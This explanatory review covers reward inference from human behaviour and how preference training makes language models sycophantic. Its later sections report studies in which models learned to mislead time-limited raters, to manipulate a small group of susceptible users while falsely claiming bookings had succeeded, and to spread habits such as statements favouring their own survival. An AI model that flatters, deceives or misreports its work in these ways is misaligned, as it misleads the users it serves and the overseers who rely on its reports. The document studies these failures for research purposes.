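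When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward.

A program that describes the true explanation needs only a short addition to compute the policy, by running the planner on the reward. Another short addition turns that policy into the third explanation in the table, by defining a planner that always outputs it, or into the fourth, by giving a reward of 1 to each action the policy takes and 0 to everything else. The third and fourth explanations are therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one. The second only needs a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward, so it is about as complex as the first.

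Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much more complex than the third and fourth ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include this difference and many others. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which actions are mistakes. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

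This measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language that describes the true explanation in a single character. Small differences in length can also matter, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But there is no obvious reason why the reversed explanation would need extra bits. "Minimise" is as short an instruction as "maximise", and a list of penalties can be as short as a list of rewards.

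### How much has to be assumed

Asking people what they want does not by itself solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. Someone who says they want to stay dry could want to get wet and also tend to say the opposite of what they mean. The agent has to assume that people's statements are true more often than not. Cederborg and Oudeyer's plan to use one signal to interpret another also works only once the agent has reason to trust one of the signals.

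People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. They hope that an agent given a few of these could learn the rest from data.

A weak assumption is sometimes enough to separate a trainer's goal from their errors. In the two-action case, knowing that the trainer is right more than half the time removes the ambiguity. Inference is harder when people reliably act against their own wishes. An agent that assumed people usually do what they want would give the reluctant smoker more cigarettes. Useful inference is therefore still possible under the theorem, but someone has to decide what counts as a mistake, because the agent can't determine that from behaviour alone.

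### Learning a person's biases from examples

A designer could try to list every bias that might matter, as Evans and colleagues did with two of them, but an incomplete list can be harmful. Suppose a student allows two weeks to write a paper and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An agent that models only short-sightedness might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and make the work take longer.

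Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), who give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. After training it on a person's behaviour, they could search for the rewards that would make the network behave as the person did.

Inferring a trainer's goal and errors together requires at least two assumptions. The first is that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This rules out some strange planners but not the reversed explanation, which can also stay the same across tasks. Shah and colleagues therefore added a second assumption, in two versions. In one, the agent knows what the person wants in some tasks, so it can learn how they plan there and apply that to the rest. In the other, the agent knows none of the goals but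 assumes the person plans nearly optimally. It first trains a network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

They tested both methods with 12 simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One person was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where a move would lead and one was underconfident. The other six were versions of these who also made random errors. The table shows the reward an agent collected by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

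| Method | Six people without random errors | Six people with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes people are optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learns both, with no such starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning calculation that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

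Across 12 people, the method that learned from known goals averaged 89.5%, and the method that started from an optimal planner averaged 86.4%. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 79.7%, and assuming optimality gave 67.0%. Learning the planner is therefore safer when a designer doesn't know what kind of errors to expect.

The fifth row is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Without the starting point, the method learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the person was optimal, it predicted 72% of their actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the same method with the starting point. A designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore pick the version whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

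Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy as a planner reduces performance much more than learning the biases improves it. This is true for people who made no random errors. An exact calculation that wrongly assumed they were optimal scored 96%, while the learned planners scored 87%. The biased people in this group usually still reached the best square, so the agent could tell where it was despite the wrong assumption. For people who made random errors, the exact calculation scored only 48%, and learning helped a great deal.

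Each method also used 8,000 examples from a single simulated person, far more than a real trainer would give. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks may not hold outside these grids. Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### What a slightly wrong model costs

No model of a person will be perfect, so a designer needs to know how much harm a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical.

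The discouraging result is that when people choose from a continuous scale, a tiny error in the agent's model of them can reverse its conclusion about what they want. Suppose someone sets a lamp to 0.7304 on a dial that runs from 0 to 1. In the agent's model, the density of choices around that setting is 2 for people who like bright light and 0.1 for people who like dim light, so the agent concludes by 20 to 1 that this person likes bright light. But suppose that people who like dim light are unusually fond of settings within 0.00005 of 0.7304, which raises their density there to 10. The correct conclusion is then dim light, by 5 to 1. That range is only 0.0001 wide, so the agent's model is wrong about only 0.1% of these people's choices (10 × 0.0001 = 0.001).

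Hong and colleagues prove that cases like this always exist when actions are continuous. For any set of observed actions and any human model, there could be a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They consider such people unlikely, because the odd habit has to coincide exactly with the actions the agent happened to see. In the lamp example, 999 out of 1,000 choices by people who like dim light would fall outside the tiny interval.

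The encouraging result is that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The constant c is larger when the person's choices distinguish more sharply between possible rewards. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so a more accurate model of people guarantees a tighter bound on the error.

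The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly requires that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward grows doesn't become attractive again as the reward grows further. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An agent that sees someone move up can't tell whether the reward is low or high.

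They simulated people who underestimated how often moves go wrong, people who were short-sighted and people who were still learning the task. Larger errors in the model of the human led to larger errors in the inferred reward, without sudden jumps. They then collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people and trained a network to imitate the players. As they moved the agent's model of the pilot step by step from near-perfect towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

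The last step of that test had to succeed, because the imitation stood in for the real person and the agent's model finally matched it. The steady fall in error before that step is more informative. Each test also involved only one unknown number, such as the size of a reward or the position of the pad. The proof assumes that only one reward fits the data, which excludes explanations such as the umbrella owner wanting to get wet. A better human model therefore reduces the error only after another assumption has ruled out all but one of the rewards that fit the data.

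### Errors that a model can and can't absorb

The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a model which assumes people act optimally is not robust to any misspecification. With the Boltzmann-rational model, the agent still learns a reward with the correct optimal policy under many kinds of misspecification. For example, someone might choose the best of three options 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, however much the options differ in value. An agent using the Boltzmann model would misjudge how much better the best option is, but would still rank it first.

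All of the standard models can infer a very wrong reward if they use the wrong discount factor, γ, or a wrong assumption about what the person's actions do. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward 100 steps later. If γ is 0.99, the later reward must be worth 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. If γ is 0.98, it must be worth about 7.5. With a delay of 500 steps, the figures are about 150 and 24,000. Given a long enough delay, any error in γ can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large.

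Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, likewise conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, whose encouraging result also covers wrong discount factors. But their result limits how large rewards can be and requires choices that point to a single answer. It also becomes weak when people look far ahead, because the bound on the divergence is

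2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in γ) / ((1 − assumed γ)(1 − true γ)).

With four actions and rewards of at most 1, assuming 0.9 when the true value is 0.8 gives a bound of 40, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The simulations suggest that typical errors are much smaller than the worst case, at least in small tasks.

How accurate the reward has to be also depends on its purpose. As Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that only needs to imitate someone can use an incorrect reward if it produces the right behaviour. But an incorrect reward isn't enough if the agent needs to know what the person really wants, for instance to help in a new situation.

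### Misjudging reliability and the available options

The rationality parameter β raises a milder version of the same problem. In the logistic model, an agent can infer only β multiplied by the difference in reward from someone's choices. Suppose a clean floor is worth 2 more to someone than a dirty one and their β is 0.5, so they prefer the clean floor 73% of the time. An agent that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 1, and an agent that assumes β = 5 infers a difference of 0.2. Both correctly rank the clean floor first. But if the electricity used for cleaning reduces the reward by 0.5, the agent that assumes β = 5 will leave the floor dirty.

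Ghosal and colleagues dealt with this by estimating β from practice tasks whose rewards they knew. Shah and colleagues used the same kind of outside knowledge when they told the agent some of the person's goals. In both cases the agent can measure a person's errors because someone has told it what a correct choice would be.

A good estimate of β doesn't help much if the person's errors aren't random. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, wrongly assuming that people made only random errors did far more harm than learning from people with the least informative bias instead of the most informative one.

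An agent can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose someone prefers fresh fish but buys frozen every week because the fresh counter has closed by the time they arrive. An agent that believes the counter was open will become more certain each week that the person prefers frozen. The person chose rationally from what was available, so the agent can't correct its error by assuming that the person makes more mistakes. Skalse and Abate cite *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) as showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

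This risk depends on how the agent collects feedback. When people compare two answers on a screen, both options are known because the agent supplied them, but when someone demonstrates a task or corrects a robot's movement, the agent has to infer what else they could have done and whether they knew about it. For example, a trainer who hasn't noticed the punish button won't respond to mistakes, and an agent that assumes they chose not to punish may treat the lack of response as approval.

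## What happens when language models are trained on people's ratings?

When a person compares two answers from a language model, the training system records which one the person chose but not why. People may prefer an answer because it is correct, because it is long and confident, or because it agrees with the user. The model can learn any of these qualities from their choices. The best-known result is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Human ratings explain some sycophancy, but models can also acquire it before anyone has rated their answers.

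### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, only one of which agrees with the user, and choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time. A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 fits these choices by giving agreement a bonus of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × (divergence from the reference model),

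where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference version. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The bonus therefore multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(0.24/λ). The table shows the effect on a model that initially agrees half the time.

| Penalty λ | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree after training |
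|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 124 | 99% |

When the penalty weight λ is 1, the model agrees as often as raters preferred agreement. Weakening the penalty makes it agree far more often, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, has a similar effect. The system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If half of all answers agree with the user and the answers are otherwise equally good, the chance of keeping an agreeing answer is 1 − 0.5^N, which is about 94% for N = 4.

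These calculations assume that agreeing with the user never lowers an answer's reward. But if the user is wrong, an agreeing answer is false, and raters who notice will mark it down. If this lowers its reward by 1, the net effect of agreeing is 0.24 − 1 = −0.76, and the same training makes the model agree less. Whether RLHF increases sycophancy therefore depends partly on how well raters recognise false answers.

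### Agreement, confidence and the raters who reward them

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when users said they liked it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The chatbots also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the real poet when asked.

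All five models had learned from human feedback, but this alone doesn't show that the feedback made them sycophantic. To test this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic model to predict people's choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

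Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, though it was not always the top one. People also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. The analysis is correlational, so answers that agreed with the user may have been better in ways that the 23 features didn't cover.

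The researchers also tested how well people recognise falsehoods. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote two kinds of reply to a user who believed one: an explanation of why the user was wrong, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and many probably couldn't tell which reply was true. Flattery is unlikely to explain their choices, because they weren't the users who held the misconceptions.

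The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The second figure exaggerates how much the model favors falsehoods, because the corrections were unexplained and each falsehood was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

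A confident tone can also hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to write either assertively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found that crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

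In the same study, assertiveness ratings correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. This could mean that people reward a confident tone or that good answers tend to sound confident. The missed errors are better evidence of bias because the researchers controlled the tone and counted the errors separately, although they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis.

Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that RLHF passes this bias on to models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

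### What reward models and optimisation do with these habits

Length is a particularly easy feature for a reward model to learn. If people preferred the longer answer in 80% of the training pairs, a reward model could get 80% of them right by counting words. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) use the term "shortcuts" for features that predict people's choices in the training data but aren't what people wanted. The researchers trained a standard reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on a separate benchmark. Its scores correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and sycophancy.

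Their own method, PRISM, measures these features and changes the training objective. It trains the reward model harder on pairs of answers that are similar in features such as length and tone, because a shortcut can't explain people's choices there. It also penalises any correlation between the features and the reward across a batch of answers. The reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero.

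PRISM chose the better answer in 87.8% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 83.6% for a standard reward model and 87.0% for the best alternative. On a benchmark that tests subtle differences in content and style, it had the highest average, 71.0%. But on the hardest pairs it scored 46.9%, worse than guessing and below another reward model's 53.0%. Removing a correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model judges content well. A correlation of zero between reward and length may not be the right target either, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it includes something the user needs.

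A biased reward model can still reduce some kinds of sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers gave in less to users' suggestions and repeated fewer of their mistakes. They were still more sycophantic than the answers the same reward model chose after the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their tastes. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the optimisation method as well as the reward model.

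### Answers that convince without being correct

If raters can't reliably spot errors, training on their ratings can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

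After RLHF, people approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. The models supported some wrong conclusions with invented or selective evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them.

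The raters had too little time to check everything, so the training rewarded errors they missed. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, and the raters had no particular liking for false answers. The theory of partly observed behaviour describes a similar situation, in which hiding an error can earn more approval than showing it. Raters with more time would probably have caught more errors, so the exact figures apply only to this amount of checking.

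Models can also learn to treat some users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models learned manipulative and deceptive tactics, such as claiming that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

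The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to identify these users and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An ordinary spot check could easily miss this. If a model manipulated 90% of the susceptible users, only 1.8% of all conversations would contain manipulation, and a random sample of 50 would have a 40% chance of containing none.

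Further safety training and filtering by AI judges helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because another language model played the users and the researchers decided which users would reward manipulation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

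On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it was fawning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company withdrew the update within days, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* says that the withdrawal took 24 hours.

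The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI says each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had helped limit sycophancy.

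A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse which answer a model learns to give. Suppose the original reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

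According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, offline evaluations didn't catch the model's sycophancy, and OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style without explicitly asking them to look for it. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different people, had responded well.

OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups would be expected to do well on these measures, so the tests could not independently check the new reward. OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only the user's first reaction. Someone might enjoy hearing that quitting their job is a brilliant idea, press thumbs-up and regret the decision a month later.

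Unlike in paid comparisons, the person who gives an answer a thumbs-up is also the person it flatters. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. But the GPT-4o episode doesn't isolate the effect of that data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said that each of the combined changes may have contributed to the sycophancy.

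### Habits that spread because they accompany good answers

A language model can pick up an unwanted habit even from raters who dislike it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with the word "AI". They trained a model so that, when a question contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned AI, and the rest were poor and didn't mention it.

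They then trained the model with ordinary RLHF. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human raters. The researchers then paired the best answer with the worst. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When people ranked answers in a separate survey, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

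The raters were choosing good answers, and those answers tended to contain the word "AI". When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the comparisons recorded only which answer was chosen, and the reward model trained on them gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. After reinforcement learning, the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI had risen from 19% to 100%.

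Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering because the model being trained on the preference data also influences those data. The model doesn't need to plan this or be aware of its training. It only has to produce better answers when it shows the habit. When the researchers made answers with and without the habit equally good, the habit didn't spread. With best-of-16 sampling, a slight difference in quality was enough to raise the habit's share from 11% to 33%.

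Replacing the reward model doesn't necessarily help. The researchers tried four independent reward models, all of which gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-N sampling still made the word more common, because choosing the better answers also meant choosing the ones that mentioned AI.

Other models can also pick up the habit from the preference data. Hahm and colleagues used the data to train two models whose good answers had no special connection with the word. The share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a further test, the habit spread even when only 5% of the pairs in an ordinary dataset had this pattern.

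The same method amplified more harmful habits, including sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Nike, and statements in favour of the model's own survival. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features slowed the spread of the word "AI", whose share peaked at 59% and 67%. However, the language models trained with them gave better answers than the original model only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for a third design that let the word spread completely.

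The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and habit into all the main experiments. They say it is an open question whether ordinary training creates such links by itself. If it does, more careful raters would not solve the problem, because the raters in this experiment judged quality correctly.

### Sycophancy that comes before preference training

Most language models go through at least two stages of training before anyone compares their answers. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three families of open models.

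Three tests measured sycophancy as a percentage, with higher figures meaning more sycophancy. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it. The opinion test measures how often the model sides with a view the user has stated, so 50% is neutral. The advice test measures how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

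| Test | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
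| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise after fine-tuning was in OLMo 3's opinions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, and came during a later stage that rewards answers a program can check. In the advice test, nearly all the increase came before preference training. Part of that score may reflect ordinary politeness, since validating someone's feelings isn't always a fault.

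The preference data still favoured sycophancy to some extent. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with users and measured how strongly each training example activated it. Preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones in all three model families. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as comparisons, and in each family the four datasets that activated the pattern most were all fine-tuning datasets. These ratios count every example equally, although comparing two answers might teach a model more than imitating a single answer.

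These findings don't rule out some influence from human raters. Other language models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so a new model could pick up raters' habits by imitating those examples. The study also covers small models, because few developers release the intermediate versions and training data this analysis needs. It can't show how a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affected GPT-4o.

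Different tests can also give different answers about where sycophancy begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. They separated how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a user's claim moves it. The lead is the logarithm of how many times more probable the model's own answer is than the one the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if

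push ≥ lead.

If a model considers its answer 20 times more probable than the alternative, its lead (the natural log of that ratio) is 3.0. A user's claim that reduces the lead by 2 doesn't change this model's answer, but it would change the answer of a model with a lead of 1.5, even though both models give the claim equal weight. Fine-tuning and preference training together made the typical lead between two and 20 times larger, so trained models could switch answers less often than base models even if users' claims influenced them just as much.

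Every base model's answers already shifted toward claims made in the question, and shifted more for a professor's claim than for one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training mostly preserved such rankings of sources. However, when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their correct answers, while the released models changed more than half of their least confident answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones.

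This seems to contradict the pushback test, in which Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than fine-tuned ones. However, Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reasons, while the pushback test used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with justifications and citations. A model that treats claims in its text as evidence could resist a bare objection but still yield to an argument. The tests also used different models and forms of answer, so the contrast may have other causes.

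Later training made some models give in more, but preference training wasn't always responsible. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training made it give in less. In the OLMo 2 family, the model gave in more after each stage. Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of each training recipe caused the difference.

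## How can biased feedback be corrected without overriding the trainer?

To correct biased feedback, a developer can change how people give it or, after collecting it, change how much each signal counts. Either way, someone has to decide which reactions are mistakes, and the trainer may disagree. Some corrections require only a rough idea of how people use a rating scale, but others require deciding which answer a person should have chosen.

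### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Fixing one rationality parameter β for everybody gives a careful choice and a biased one the same weight. Horter and colleagues instead give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = logistic(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around that point. In the main experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A comparison with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.953, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.047. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

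−log(logistic(β × (reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected answer))),

so a comparison with a β near zero has almost no influence.

D describes the choice rather than the question. The Linda question misleads most people, but someone who correctly says that she is more likely to be a bank teller was not misled, so that label should get full weight. On a small set of questions, accuracy was 54.6% when β depended on the choice. When β depended only on how misleading the situation was, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with no correction.

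For the main experiment, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one. They constructed the labels themselves, giving every training question three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the sound answer. They then fitted a reward model to these labels and used it to train Mistral 7B, an open language model. On 2,900 new questions, the trained model chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β and 42.4% for Mistral 7B without this training.

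### Why a single β can't correct the bias

A fixed β changes the size of the learned reward but not its direction. Let Δ be the reward of the biased answer minus the reward of the sound one. Three biased labels for every sound one have the same effect as a labeller who picks the worse answer 75% of the time, so the best fit is

Δ = ln 3 / β ≈ 1.10 / β.

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the biased answer's lead in reward from 1.10 to 11.0, because the model must assign a bigger difference in reward to explain the same choices. The biased answer stays ahead for every positive β. A negative β would reverse this ranking, but also the ranking on every question where people chose well.

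Giving the labels different values of β can change which answer the reward moves towards. Starting from Δ = 0, each label pulls the reward towards the answer the person chose, with a strength proportional to its β. Three biased labels with a β of 0.047 have a combined strength of 0.14, so a single sound label with a β of 0.953 outweighs them. If there are n biased labels for each sound one, the reward moves towards the sound answer when the sound label's β is more than n times that of a biased label.

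This also shows why the method depends on the judge. If the judge barely distinguishes the two answers, with D values of 0.40 and 0.42, the sound label gets a β of 0.50 and each biased label gets 0.35. Three biased labels together then outweigh one sound label by about two to one, and the model learns the bias.

### How much of the improvement comes from the judge

Horter and colleagues also varied the proportion of biased labels. The table shows how often the trained model chose the sound answer.

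| Sound labels : biased labels | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the first row, the labels cancel out and give no information about which answer is better, so the model with a fixed β is close to guessing. The adjusted model's accuracy of 82.7% is almost the same as the judge's own, 82.2% on a separate set of questions. In the other two rows, most labels favoured the wrong answer. The information about which answer was right must therefore have come almost entirely from the judge. The researchers didn't train a model directly on the judge's verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether the labels added anything.

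Results for individual biases fit this explanation. The model improved by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and by at most one point for the four that the judge detected with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues note that even a judge no better than chance did no further damage, but the model already got over 98% of questions wrong, so it had almost no room to get worse.

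For each bias, the researchers also checked the judge's scores against 20 labelled examples and reversed them if the judge tended to misidentify which answer was biased. They used questions with known answers to choose θ and k. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone could not have supplied this information.

A judge that works well on these labels could do harm on ordinary ones. Suppose it flags 80% of biased choices and mistakenly flags 20% of sound ones. If 750 of 1,000 choices are biased, it flags 600 biased choices and 50 sound ones, so 92% of its flags are correct. If only 100 are biased, it flags 80 biased choices and 180 sound ones, so 69% of the choices it discounts are sound.

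The method also improved a second model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Training Mistral 7B this way did not significantly change its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Neither test used labels from people, so it remains unknown how well the method handles the bias in real feedback.

### Adjusting for how each trainer uses a scale

Some distortions come from how people use a rating scale rather than what they think of the behaviour. A 6 out of 10 is praise from a strict teacher but criticism from a generous one. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured such differences and developed an algorithm, STEADY, that adjusts for them without having to determine whether a rating is right.

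Ninety Mechanical Turk workers rated 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10. The workers weren't told that the second 100 clips were identical to the first 100. The table shows how often workers gave the same clip the same rating both times, and how often they would have by clicking at random.

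| Type of rating | Agreement with their own earlier rating | Agreement from random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

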